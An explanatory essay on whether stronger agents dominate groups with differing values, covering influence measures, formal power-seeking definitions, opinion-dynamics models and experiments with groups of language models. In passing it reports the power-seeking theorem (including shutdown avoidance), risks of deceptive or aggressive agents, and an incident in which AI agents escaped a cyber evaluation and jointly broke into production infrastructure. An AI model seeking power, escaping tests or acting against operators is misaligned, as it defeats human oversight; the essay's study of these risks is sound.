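# Do More Powerful Agents Come to Dominate Systems of Agents with Different Values?

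## What do power, influence and dominance mean among agents with different values?

States, firms and political parties have to deal with others who want different things, and more recently AI systems that talk and trade with one another do too. Political scientists, economists and computer scientists have studied what happens when such agents differ in strength. In some of their models the strongest agent ends up deciding the outcome, while in others each agent keeps a portion of it or the weaker agents limit what the strong one can do.

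In a hypothetical region, four countries surround one lake, and none of them can move away from it. North earns 40 percent of the region's income, and East, South and West earn 20 percent each. North wants to fish the lake heavily for export, East wants a nature reserve, South wants hydropower, and West wants the water high enough for its barges. South has the best engineers, and West owns the only sluice at the lake's outlet.

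Each country here is an *agent*, meaning anything that chooses actions to pursue its goals, whether a person, an organisation, a state or an AI system. An agent's *values* are what it ultimately wants, as distinct from what it believes. East and South could agree on every fact about the fish stock and still disagree about what the lake should be like.

*Power* is what an agent can bring about, and the lake shows three sources of it. North has resources, South has capability, and West has position. Position is the easiest to overlook. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how an AI agent that can create communication links between other agents can steer what the group agrees on, so a small group may control a much larger population. The manipulators don't need more resources or capability than the other agents to do this.

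*Influence* is the weight that an agent's opinions or values actually have in the collective outcome. An agent's *influence share* is its fraction of the total, so the shares add up to one. An agent can have more power than another without having more influence. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) measures how far AI models shift their judgments when they see those of other models. The size of the shift depended mainly on how susceptible a model was, and less on whose judgments it saw. Some models became more certain of their own view when they saw an opposing one. Smaller models often persuaded about as well as larger ones, so ranking the models by capability would not have predicted their influence.

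*Dominance* means that one agent's influence share is so large that the others hardly affect the outcome. *Entrenchment* means making a lead, or the leader's values, hard for anyone to reverse later. North might set the water level for ten years and lose control to a treaty in the eleventh, which would be dominance without entrenchment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI, arguing that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the available means of correction fail. Entrenchment can also occur without a dominant agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists informal habits of coordination that become hard to reverse once enough agents follow them, regardless of who started them.

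### Three questions in one

The claim that the strongest will win usually combines several claims. These may include the claim that some agent will come to dominate and the further claim that it will be the agent that began strongest. If North begins strongest but West uses its sluice to gain control of the whole lake, an agent has come to dominate, but not the one that began strongest.

Dominance may also mean that the winner's values spread. North could outvote East every year while East still wants its reserve, or the people of East could gradually come to want the fish. The water level is the same either way, but East will reverse the policy as soon as it gets the chance unless its people's values have changed.

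An experiment with AI models shows why the questions need separate answers. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) formed a population of 24 agents from eight copies each of a large, a medium and a small model from the same family. Each agent chose among three meaningless five-letter labels and remembered the last 20 labels it had heard. At the start, each agent's memory contained only the label assigned to its model. Then, repeatedly, a randomly chosen speaker said a label and a randomly chosen listener added it to its memory. The instructions included no reward or goal of agreement.

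In all seven model families, the population most often settled on the strongest model's label. With only two labels and two models, the larger model won between 67 and 83 percent of runs in the four families tested. When Minegishi and colleagues mixed three models of nearly equal size from different families, the wins split 39, 36 and 25 percent, close to chance.

One label tends to take over, usually that of the most capable model. The three groups were the same size, so none had an advantage in numbers. The experiment doesn't show how values spread, because the labels are random strings and a model can adopt another's label without giving up any of its goals.

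### The effective number of agents

Whether influence is concentrated is a question of degree, so it helps to have a number. A convenient one comes from the study of party systems, where Laakso and Taagepera (1979), in *"Effective" Number of Parties*, introduced it. Square each agent's share, add up the squares, and divide one by the result:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If influence around the lake follows income, the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Their squares add up to 0.28, so N is about 3.6, which means influence is as concentrated as it would be among 3.6 equally influential countries. If North's weight doubles and the others' weights stay the same, the shares become 4/7, 1/7, 1/7 and 1/7. The squares then add up to 19/49, and N falls to about 2.6, even though there are still four countries.

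A known weakness of the measure is that very different configurations can produce the same value. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties*, a value of 3.00 can come from three, four or 23 parties. The weakness matters a good deal for the study of dominance, as the last two rows below show.

| Influence shares | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| four at 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
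| 0.4, three at 0.2 | 0.40 | 3.6 |
| 4/7, three at 1/7 | 0.57 | 2.6 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.3 | 0.35 | 3.0 |
| 0.55, three at 0.1, fifteen at 0.01 | 0.55 | 3.0 |

Under majority rule, the agent with 0.55 decides everything, while nobody in the row above can decide anything alone. We should therefore report the largest share alongside the effective number, N, which can never be smaller than one divided by the largest share. Rose Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that no country today earns more than a quarter of world GDP. If influence were proportional to income, the effective number of countries would be at least four. Income is only one source of power, so this is a rough lower bound at best.

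The same calculation can be applied to the naming game by treating a model's win rate as its share of influence. The three models of similar size have an effective number of 2.9 out of a possible 3. In the Gemma 4 family, the largest model won 78 percent of runs, so the effective number is between 1.5 and 1.6, however the other two models split the remaining wins. These figures are averages over many runs. In a single run that reaches consensus, one label has all the influence and the effective number is 1. A system can therefore look fairly balanced on average and still produce a total winner in every run, so a forecast of dominance should specify whether it is about the average or a single run.

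The number also doesn't depend on who has the influence. It would stay the same if North and West traded places, so it helps answer whether influence concentrates, but not the other two questions.

### Power as the average ability to attain goals

Power is harder to define than shares of influence, which describe what happened, because power concerns what an agent could do, whatever it turns out to want. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proposes a definition for a single agent, based on an old idea in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives people power because it helps with most goals, and a person in chains has little power because they can't achieve most goals.

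The formal setting is a Markov decision process, a world of states in which the agent's action at each step determines, perhaps with some chance, the next state. A reward function R assigns a number to every state and stands for one possible goal. For each goal, compute V*, the most total reward that the agent could collect from its present state s, where a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later. Then average over many goals:

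POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

For example, suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2, so the agent's POWER is 1/2. An agent that can either stay put or move to a neighboring state and stay there can choose the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3. If an agent can reach any of n states in one step and stay there, its POWER is n/(n + 1), so extra options have value to an agent even before its goals are known.

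A state's POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to sit in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER of all. Turner and colleagues therefore compare states across whole families of goal distributions. They prove that if one state offers a copy of another's options plus additional ones, it has at least as much POWER under most distributions. This is a good answer to the mathematical problem, but it doesn't show that the goals of actual agents resemble those in a typical distribution from the family.

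"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power. Many environments have these symmetries, including many in which the agent can be shut down. The result is one reason to expect agents with quite different values to pursue the same intermediate goals. But the theorem concerns optimal behaviour, and a trained AI system need not be optimal for any reward function.

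Stavrianos, in a project that Turner mentored, extended the definition to several agents. Once others are present, what an agent can get depends on what they do. So hold everyone else's strategy fixed, and ask how well agent i could do against it, averaged over the goals tᵢ that it might have:

POWERᵢ(σ) = average over tᵢ of [max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here aᵢ is agent i's action, σ₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' strategies, and fᵢ is agent i's expected reward.

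In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total. Suppose two players each show a coin. One earns 1 if the coins match, the other earns 1 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing, so the total is always 1. If both always show heads, the first player wins every round and has a POWER of 1. The second loses every round but could win by switching to tails, so it also has a POWER of 1. Their POWER adds up to 2, even though their rewards add up to 1. If both instead choose at random with even odds, neither can earn more than 1/2 on average, and their POWER adds up to 1.

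Stavrianos proves that this holds in general. A player's POWER is the payoff from their best available reply to the other players, so it is at least as large as the payoff they actually get. These actual payoffs add up to c, so total POWER is at least c. It equals c exactly when no player could do better by changing only their own strategy, a situation called a Nash equilibrium.

A group of blunderers has more total power than a group of experts because the measure counts opportunities, and every blunder is an opportunity for someone else. As players improve, those opportunities disappear. At equilibrium the total is fixed, so one player can have more power only if another has less. Stavrianos takes this to suggest that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter, at least when their interests are completely opposed.

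The conclusion changes when the players' interests overlap. Suppose both players earn 1 when the coins match. If both show heads, each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2, although neither is making a mistake. Stavrianos suspected, but did not prove, that players with identical rewards can all have their best-case power at the same time. They would also have to coordinate, because if both players in this game choose at random, each has a POWER of only 1/2.

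The lake example falls somewhere between the two games, because the countries compete over the water level but all four might gain from a flood warning system. *Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988), a Harvard dissertation, similarly concludes that one party's gain is another's loss if power means control over others, but that everyone's power can in principle rise together if power means the capacity to carry out one's own intentions. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) develops a computable measure of human power and proposes it as an objective for AI agents.

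### Where AI agents come in

None of these measures explains why shares change over time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, collects possible reasons why they change in populations of AI agents. Two of the seven risk factors in its taxonomy are directly relevant to dominance.

Developers and users copy the agents that perform well and discard the rest. If they judge performance relative to other agents, one agent's loss becomes another's gain, even on a task where both could have done well. This selection pressure pushes a game of overlapping interests towards the constant-sum case, and Hammond and colleagues think it could favour aggressive or deceptive agents. They also foresee that people with stronger agents, or more of them, could out-negotiate and exploit everyone else, a world in which "might makes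 right".

The other is the network effect, in which small changes in who connects to whom alter the behaviour of the whole group. AI systems may prefer to deal with other AI systems because these respond faster or cost less. Some agents then accumulate links, which makes them more central than anyone intended and gives them more power. A few underlying models may also drive many apparently separate agents, so counting agents overstates the number of independent parties.

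In its February 2025 announcement, *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation said that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. By October 2026, Minegishi and colleagues could cite an incident in which AI agents escaped an internal cyber evaluation and coordinated with one another as they broke into Hugging Face's production infrastructure. The incident is evidence that groups of agents can act together against their operators' wishes, but not yet that one agent comes to dominate the group.

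## Does influence concentrate when agents only exchange opinions?

Agents can gain or lose influence just by talking. Suppose each of the four countries around the lake sends a delegate to a committee that settles one question after another, beginning with the water level. The delegates state their opinions, listen and revise their views, but they can't pay, threaten or outvote each other. Sociologists have modelled discussions like this since the 1950s, and engineers later began doing so too. In their models, talk alone can give one delegate most of the influence, depending on who listens to whom and what makes delegates stubborn.

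### Influence as centrality

The simplest model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, is repeated averaging. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions, possibly including its own. If yᵢ(t) is agent i's opinion in round t and wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to j, then

yᵢ(t + 1) = wᵢ₁y₁(t) + wᵢ₂y₂(t) + … + wᵢₙyₙ(t)

Each agent's weights add up to one and stay fixed during the discussion. Together they form the influence network.

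Suppose North gives a third of its weight to each of the other three delegates. East, South and West each give two thirds to North and a sixth to each of the remaining two. For now, nobody gives any weight to their own opinion. North starts at a water level of 10 metres and the others at 5. After one round, North is at 5 metres and the others are at 8.3. After two, North is at 8.3 and the others are at 6.1. The gap shrinks by a third each round, and all four converge on 7 metres.

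Seven is 0.4 times North's opening opinion plus 0.2 times each of the others'. These weights would be the same for any opening opinions, and they are the agents' *centralities*. To find agent i's centrality γᵢ, take each agent j that listens to i and let cⱼᵢ be the fraction that i gets of the weight j gives to others. Multiply this by j's own centrality and add up the results:

γᵢ = γ₁c₁ᵢ + γ₂c₂ᵢ + … + γₙcₙᵢ (where cᵢᵢ = 0)

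North has three listeners, each with a centrality of 0.2 and each giving it a weight of two thirds, so its own centrality is 0.4. Having listeners helps an agent, and having central listeners helps it more. As long as each agent puts the same weight on its own opinion as every other agent does on theirs, influence in this model equals centrality. North's income and South's engineers matter only if they make the others listen. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (Noorazar, 2020) gives the condition for consensus, which is that after some number of rounds, at least one agent's opening opinion must have reached everybody.

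Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when a large group that averages like this arrives at the truth. Suppose each agent's initial opinion is the truth plus an independent error with variance v. The error in the consensus then has variance v × (s₁² + … + sₙ²), where sᵢ is agent i's share of influence. This equals v/N, where N is the effective number of agents. The sum of squares lies between the square of the largest share and the largest share itself, so as the group grows, the error disappears exactly when the largest share shrinks to zero.

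Adding members is therefore not enough to dilute influence. Suppose everyone keeps a tenth of their weight, a single hub spreads the rest of its weight over the whole group, and everyone else gives the rest of theirs to the hub. The hub then has half the influence however large the group is, and the effective number stays below 4. Golub and Jackson's result also concerns only questions with a true answer, such as the size of the fish stock. When one country wants a reserve and another wants room for barges, there is no true water level for averaging to converge on.

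### Holding on to a first opinion

DeGroot averaging ends in agreement in any well-connected group, which is not how most committees work. Friedkin and Johnsen extended the model so that agents keep a pull towards the opinion they started with:

yᵢ(t + 1) = aᵢ × (weighted average of current opinions) + (1 − aᵢ) × yᵢ(0)

Here aᵢ is the agent's *susceptibility* and 1 − aᵢ its *stubbornness*. If all four delegates have a stubbornness of one half, North settles at 8.1 metres and the others at 6.25. Since there is no longer a single outcome, an agent's influence is now the average effect of its opening opinion on everyone's final opinions. North's share falls from 0.40 to 0.34, and the others have 0.22 each. Equal stubbornness makes influence more even because every agent keeps some control over its own final opinion.

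Unequal stubbornness can do the opposite. If West puts 1 percent of its weight on its opening opinion in every round and the other three put none on theirs, everyone eventually adopts West's opening opinion, even though North is still twice as central. Each round of averaging weakens the others' opening opinions, while West keeps adding its own back in. *Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks* (Tian, Fontan and colleagues, 2025) accordingly assigns zero power to any agent with no stubbornness in such a group.

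### When influence feeds on itself

Real committees meet more than once, and a delegate who got their way last time may be harder to persuade the next time. Friedkin (2012), in *A Formal Theory of Reflected Appraisals in the Evolution of Power*, theorized that people's openness to influence depends on how much they controlled earlier outcomes. Jia, Mirtabatabaei and colleagues, in *Opinion Dynamics and the Evolution of Social Power in Influence Networks*, combined this theory with DeGroot averaging. In the resulting DeGroot-Friedkin model, an agent's influence on one issue becomes the weight it gives its own opinion on the next (its self-weight). It divides the rest of its weight among the others in the same proportions as before.

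A higher self-weight brings more influence. An agent that keeps half its weight for itself replaces its opinion only half as fast, so its opening opinion stays in circulation twice as long. In general, influence is proportional to centrality divided by one minus self-weight. If xᵢ(s) is agent i's self-weight on issue s, then

xᵢ(s + 1) = K × γᵢ / (1 − xᵢ(s))

where K is whatever number makes the shares add up to one.

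This is a feedback loop, so it's natural to expect it to run away until one agent has everything. Usually it doesn't. At equilibrium the self-weights no longer change, which means that xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) must be proportional to γᵢ. Take the lake committee, with centralities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. If North's share is x, each of the others has (1 − x)/3, and since North is twice as central,

x(1 − x) = 2 × (1 − x)/3 × (2 + x)/3

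Dividing both sides by 1 − x gives 9x = 4 + 2x, so x = 4/7. The shares are 4/7, 1/7, 1/7 and 1/7. North is twice as central as East but has four times the influence, and the effective number of countries falls from 3.6 to 2.6. North now has more than half of the total influence, although no country has changed how it divides its attention among the others.

The process stops short of complete dominance because a near-monopoly is unstable. If North had 99 percent of the influence, the others' combined share would grow from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent on the next issue. The growth factor is (1 − γ)/γ, which for North is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

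That factor falls to 1 when an agent's centrality is one half, and no agent can be more central than that. An agent's centrality comes entirely from its listeners, so it can't exceed the sum of everyone else's. It reaches one half only in a *star*, where all the others listen to one hub and to nobody else. In a star the others' share never recovers, and the hub ends up with all the influence. *Opinion Dynamics and Social Power Evolution* (Jia, Friedkin and Bullo, 2017) simulates a star with ten agents. The nine outer agents each had a centrality of 1/18 and ended with no influence.

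The takeover is slow, though. If the lake committee were a star network and everyone began with equal self-weights, the hub would have 7/8 of the influence after ten issues and would pass 99 percent only after about 150 issues.

At the other extreme, agents with equal centralities end up with equal shares, even if they don't all talk to each other. If North listens only to East, East only to South, South only to West and West only to North, each has a centrality and a long-run share of 1/4.

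### Why a head start fades

These long-run shares don't depend on how the agents began. The table follows the lake committee from two starting points. In the first, all four delegates have the same self-weight. In the second, East's delegate has a self-weight of 0.90 and the other three share the remaining 0.10.

| Issues discussed | North's share, equal start | North's share, confident East | East's share, confident East |
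|---|---|---|---|
| none (initial self-weight) | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| long run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

East dominates the first discussion, but North has overtaken it by the third. East's confidence makes its opinion last longer, but few others pass that opinion on, so East has less influence than its self-weight would suggest. East then lowers its self-weight to match its influence.

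Ye, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of Social Power in Social Networks with Dynamic Topology*, proved that this happens in general, and that the effect of the initial self-weights dies out exponentially fast. Their proof also covers networks that change from one issue to the next, as in a government cabinet that listens to the defence minister on defence and to someone else on pensions. In that case the shares keep changing, but two cabinets that start differently and go through the same sequence of networks soon have the same shares. In a simulation with six agents and five networks in random order, they gave three agents initial self-weights of 0.95 and the other three zero, then tried a different set of starting values. The shares in the two runs had converged by about the tenth issue.

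They also found a limit on an agent's long-run influence. Unless the network is a star, an agent with centrality γ always has a share below γ/(1 − γ). For North that limit is 2/3, somewhat above its actual share of 4/7. If every centrality is below 1/3, no agent can end up with more than half. If all centralities shrink towards zero as a group grows, the long-run shares do too, so a group that meets Golub and Jackson's condition continues to meet it.

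The rule doesn't work in reverse. Ye and colleagues write at one point that a network will have a majority holder whenever an agent's centrality is 1/3 or more, but three equally central agents each have a centrality of exactly 1/3 and end up with a third of the influence. Their more careful version, that such a network is highly likely to have a majority holder if it is large, is more reliable.

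There are exceptions to the forgetting. An agent that begins with a self-weight of exactly 1 never listens to anyone and permanently keeps all the influence. The exponential result does not cover star networks, although the hub still ends up with all the influence from any other start. Forgetting also requires a connected group, in which every agent's opinion can reach every other agent, at least indirectly. Jia and colleagues studied a variant in which agents adjust their self-weights during a discussion instead of after it. In a connected group, this variant leads to the same long-run shares of influence. But if the group contains several circles whose members listen only to each other, any initial division of power among the circles can last forever.

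The model fairly clearly implies that the best-placed agent in a connected group ends up with the most influence, even if it didn't start with the most. Powerful agents can still come out ahead, however, because only a head start in confidence fades. If an agent's wealth or skill wins it listeners, that advantage is part of the network and lasts.

The proof also doesn't cover a group whose members start paying more attention to whoever won last time. Ye and colleagues mention this as a realistic reason for networks to change. Two groups with different early winners would then go through different networks, and the theorem applies only when both groups go through the same ones.

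### Fixed and growing stubbornness

The DeGroot-Friedkin model leaves out any lasting attachment to a first opinion. Suppose the four delegates again have a fixed stubbornness of one half, while their self-weights still follow their past influence. North's long-run share is then 5/14, or 0.36, and the others have 3/14 each. North had 0.34 without the feedback, so the feedback adds very little. When nobody was stubborn, it raised North's share from 0.40 to 0.57. Lasting stubbornness on all sides therefore protects the weaker agents' shares, but it also makes disagreement permanent.

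But stubbornness might also grow with success. *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016) analyses a version in which an agent's stubbornness equals its self-weight, so an agent that prevails becomes both more confident and more attached to its opening opinion. In the paper's simulations, one member of almost any connected group ends up with nearly all the influence, and the others adopt that member's opening opinion. One of the rare exceptions is a group whose members all give each other equal weight. If the network changes sharply from issue to issue, the dominant member can lose its position, but another member then moves towards dominance.

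A small change in assumptions therefore turns a moderate lead into near-total dominance. The outcome depends on the empirical question of whether people's resistance to persuasion is a stable trait or something they gain by winning.

All of these versions also require agents to know how much influence they had. That is hard to work out, since an exact calculation needs every weight and every agent's stubbornness. Tian and colleagues propose a rule that uses only local information. Each agent looks at those who listen to it, how much weight they give it and how stubborn they are. It then updates its estimate p of its own power:

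pᵢ(k + 1) = (1 − aᵢ) × [1/n + sum over listeners j of aⱼwⱼᵢpⱼ(k)/(1 − aⱼ)]

The 1/n is there because an agent that keeps its own opinion always has some influence, at least over itself. The rest comes from its listeners' estimates of their own power.

If all agents are at least slightly stubborn and the network is fixed, these estimates converge exponentially to the true values from any starting guess. Tian and colleagues tested this with 15 agents, and the errors disappeared even though the initial guesses ranged between −3 and 3 and real shares lie between 0 and 1. When agents also use their mistaken estimates as self-weights, convergence requires further conditions. Agents who overestimate their own power can therefore correct the mistake if their listeners give them honest feedback. Tian and colleagues regard it as an open question how people actually come to know their own power.

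### The test on human groups

Friedkin and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether people's self-weights follow their past influence. They randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to 30 groups of four, and each group discussed 15 dilemmas in random order. In one dilemma, described in *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (Ravazzi, Dabbene and colleagues, 2020), the students imagined investing an inheritance either in safe securities with low returns or in riskier ones that might pay much more.

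Before each discussion, every student privately noted how confident they would have to be, from 0 to 100 percent, to take the risky option. The group then talked until opinions had settled, under either high or low pressure to agree. Afterwards, each student recorded a final opinion and divided 100 units among the group's four members, including themselves, to show whose views had shaped their own. Friedkin and colleagues used these allocations as the weights of the network and calculated each student's influence from them.

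The model described single discussions well. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with students' final opinions and 0.81 with how far each student moved. Of the 450 discussions, 37 percent ended in disagreement, which DeGroot averaging can't produce in a connected group. Another 32 percent ended with everyone adopting one member's opening opinion, and 31 percent with a compromise.

Past influence also predicted students' later self-weight and influence, and the relationship grew stronger over the series of issues. On the second issue, students with 10 percentage points more average past influence had a self-weight about 5 points higher and about 2 points more influence. By the fifteenth issue, the same difference went with a self-weight about 17 points higher and about 9 points more influence.

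The estimated length of a discussion also fell, from about 15 minutes to 11. Students gave weight to fewer of the others. The share of possible links in use fell from 84 percent to 67 percent by the eleventh issue, then rose slightly. More students reported that nobody had influenced them.

This is decent evidence that influence persists and builds up, but weaker evidence for the proposed cause. Some people are consistently more stubborn or persuasive than others, and an average over fourteen discussions identifies them more reliably than a single discussion does. The predictions would then improve as the discussions went on even if nobody reacted to past success.

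The measurements also overlap, because Friedkin and colleagues calculated influence partly from the students' self-weights, and influence and self-weight had a correlation of 0.77. A student who always claimed a high self-weight would therefore tend to score high on influence and then claim a high self-weight on the next issue, which would appear to confirm the theory.

The groups also didn't reach the predicted end state, in which one member has nearly all the influence. The students' average influence levelled off at unequal values, but averages over a growing number of issues tend to level off anyway. Agreement didn't become more common over the sequence of issues either. The experiment is evidence that influence becomes more unequal in small groups with a common task and little at stake, but it doesn't show how far this would go.

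### Where the weights come from

All the models here require a network showing how much weight each agent gives to the others' opinions. In a group of four, researchers can ask the members for these weights. Jia and colleagues used data on who went to whom for advice among 21 managers at an American manufacturer. If a manager consulted five colleagues, each of the five got a weight of one fifth. The equal weights are a guess, and they had to drop four managers whom nobody consulted. In large populations, as Ravazzi and colleagues point out, researchers can only infer the weights from behaviour. This is difficult because people befriend others who already resemble them, so two friends may agree without either having influenced the other.

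The weights agents give each other's opinions determine nearly the whole outcome, so a forecast of who will dominate can only be as accurate as its account of who listens to whom. An agent that wants more influence has a strong incentive to try to change those weights.

The models also assume that agents give each other the same weight however far apart their opinions are. Other models let agents ignore opinions too distant from their own. In a well-known model that Noorazar describes, opinions lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and two agents influence each other only if their opinions differ by no more than r. The population splits into roughly 1/(2r) camps, so r = 0.1 would give about five camps, too far apart to influence each other. Agents with very different values may well behave like this, and then no single agent could dominate by talk alone.

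Finally, these are models of opinions, and a stated opinion about the water level mixes beliefs with values. Averaging makes sense for beliefs, because another delegate's estimate of the fish stock is evidence of its size. It's much less clear why East should want a reserve less after hearing that North wants to export fish.

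## When AI models and people deliberate, who sways whom?

Researchers who study opinion networks among people have to ask them how much weight they give each other's opinions, or infer it from their behaviour. AI models are easier to study because an experimenter can have each one express its opinion in numbers every round, repeat the same discussion many times, and replace one participant while keeping the rest the same. Most of these experiments use language models, the systems behind chatbots, and some also include people.

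### Five copies of one model

Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, had groups of five AI agents discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds. In each round, every agent explained its view, chose an answer and gave a probability for each option. Every agent could read all the others' reasoning. The questions came from three standard sets: 300 from MMLU-Pro, which tests academic knowledge, 300 from BBQ, which tests for social bias, and 100 from CommonsenseQA. The models were GPT-5.4 Mini and two versions of Qwen2.5, with 14 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size).

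In some groups, all five agents had the same instructions. In others, each had its own field of expertise, communication style or role, such as doctor, mathematician or careless student. Bause and colleagues report results separately for each model and mention no differences between agents other than the instructions. Each group therefore seems to have consisted of five copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when some agents are more capable than others.

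They fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which agents remain partly anchored to their first opinion, to each discussion separately. The model matched the stated probabilities closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.002. In this model, an agent's influence is the weight of its opening opinion in the group's final average.

The groups consistently reached agreement, and one or a few agents had most of the influence over it. The division of influence varied by question, so a group can have a dominant member in one discussion without having a permanent leader.

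Confidence was among the best predictors of influence. Bause and colleagues calculated it from an agent's opening probabilities. If agent j gives probability sⱼ(c) to option c, and there are d options, its confidence is

Cⱼ = 1 + (sum over c of sⱼ(c) × log sⱼ(c)) / log d

Confidence is 0 for an agent that finds all options equally likely and 1 for one that is certain of a single option. An agent's confidence relative to the other agents predicted its influence better than its confidence alone. Competence, measured as the probability an agent gave to the correct answer, also correlated with influence, but less strongly.

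A statistical model that used such variables explained about 70 percent of the variation in influence. It also predicted with 90 percent accuracy whether a given agent would be the most influential, but always guessing "no" would be right 80 percent of the time, because only one agent in five is the most influential.

Stubborn agents were also the most influential, but part of that correlation comes from the formula for influence, which multiplies by an agent's stubbornness. An agent with no stubbornness therefore gets no influence, whatever it contributed to the discussion. A more informative result is that agents who began confident changed their answers less often, whether or not the majority agreed with them. Roles also made a difference. Bause and colleagues take this as a sign that how confident an agent seems to the others matters, but telling an agent that it is a rookie who always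 makes mistakes may well lower its actual confidence too.

### Which model leads a mixed group?

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which five different models discussed a fictional person called Noah, chosen so that the models would have little prior knowledge. Each model started with an assigned stance, from strongly positive to strongly negative, and posted a short message in each of 20 rounds. Software scored how positive each message was, and the researchers used the scores to estimate how much weight each model gave to the others.

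The models' influence was very uneven, but it didn't follow their size. Applying the centrality calculation to the estimated DeGroot weights gives Mistral Large 36 percent of the influence, Qwen2.5 32 percent, DeepSeek V3 16 percent, Llama 3.3 9 percent and GPT-4o mini 7 percent. DeepSeek V3 ranked third even though it was by far the largest of the five, with 671 billion parameters. The effective number of agents is 3.7 out of 5.

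In a second discussion, the models could also still see their opening messages, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The estimates imply that Mistral Large would eventually have more than 99 percent of the influence. That forecast depends on its estimated stubbornness, which was only 0.14 but compared with practically none for the other four models, and which was estimated from a single short conversation. He and colleagues warn that different starting stances might produce different patterns. Qwen2.5 and Mistral Large both began between the two extremes, which could explain why they influenced the others.

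*Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, likewise concludes that deference between different models doesn't follow a fixed hierarchy. It covers both factual and subjective questions. Smaller models deferred to larger ones most of the time, but larger models deferred more often when the experimenters rotated the answers. Instructions to the models could also change which model deferred.

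Size matters more in the naming game, in which models converge on one of several meaningless labels. Minegishi and colleagues attribute the larger models' success to what they call assertion strength. An agent with a strength of zero uses each label in proportion to how often it appears in the agent's memory. An agent with a high strength uses the most common label more often than that, so an occasional foreign label hardly affects what it passes on. In the Gemma 4 family, they estimated a strength of 3.44 for the large model, 3.19 for the medium and 2.52 for the small.

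If xₖ is the share of label k in what the agents say, and wₖ is the strength of the model that introduced it, then in their account

rate of change of xₖ = xₖ × [wₖxₖ − (w₁x₁² + w₂x₂² + w₃x₃²)]

When each label has a one-third share, the term in square brackets is 0.13 for the large model's label, 0.05 for the medium model's and −0.18 for the small model's. The small model's label starts to disappear immediately. The medium model's label grows at first and then declines, because a label spreads faster the more common it already is.

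For the same reason, a moderate majority of weaker agents might be able to offset the gap in capability. If the large and small models' labels were the only two, the equation would favour the small model's label once that label made up more than about 58 percent of the population's output. This threshold comes from a fitted equation whose predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured changes, so it's a rough guide at best.

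Minegishi and colleagues conjecture that larger models assert themselves more because they are better at picking up patterns from the text they are given. No agent in the game is trying to win. In the runs they plot, all the agents drift towards a mixture of labels before the large model's label takes over, so the larger models don't simply stick to their original label.

A group's final opinion may also come from something that no member brought to the discussion. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, simulated discussions of contested topics among agents built on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They tested which ingredients an opinion model needs to predict the results. The important addition was a pull towards an opinion b that depends on the topic and the underlying model, but not on the stance the agent started with:

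zᵢ(t + 1) = λ₁ × (weighted average of current opinions) + λ₂ × zᵢ(0) + λ₃ × b

Here zᵢ(t) is agent i's opinion in round t, and the three λs add up to one. Including the pull reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 percent.

Averaging the equation over the group, with agents weighted by centrality, gives a long-run opinion of (λ₂ × average opening opinion + λ₃ × b) / (λ₂ + λ₃). With λ₂ = 0.1 and λ₃ = 0.3, three quarters of the outcome comes from b and the rest from all the agents' opening opinions together. If λ₂ is zero, the opening opinions have no effect. An agent might therefore look dominant merely because it started near b, when the real influence would lie with whoever trained the model.

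Who talks to whom still affects whether agents come to agree. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had agents debate in pairs whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. They varied how strongly the network linked agents who already agreed. Opinions converged more easily when agents often met opponents, and could stay apart when agents mostly met allies. The pattern varied considerably between models, even on comparable networks.

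### Do weaker models drag stronger ones down?

When a question has a correct answer, we can check whether a persuasive agent was right. In a typical experiment, known as multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's reasoning and then can revise their answers.

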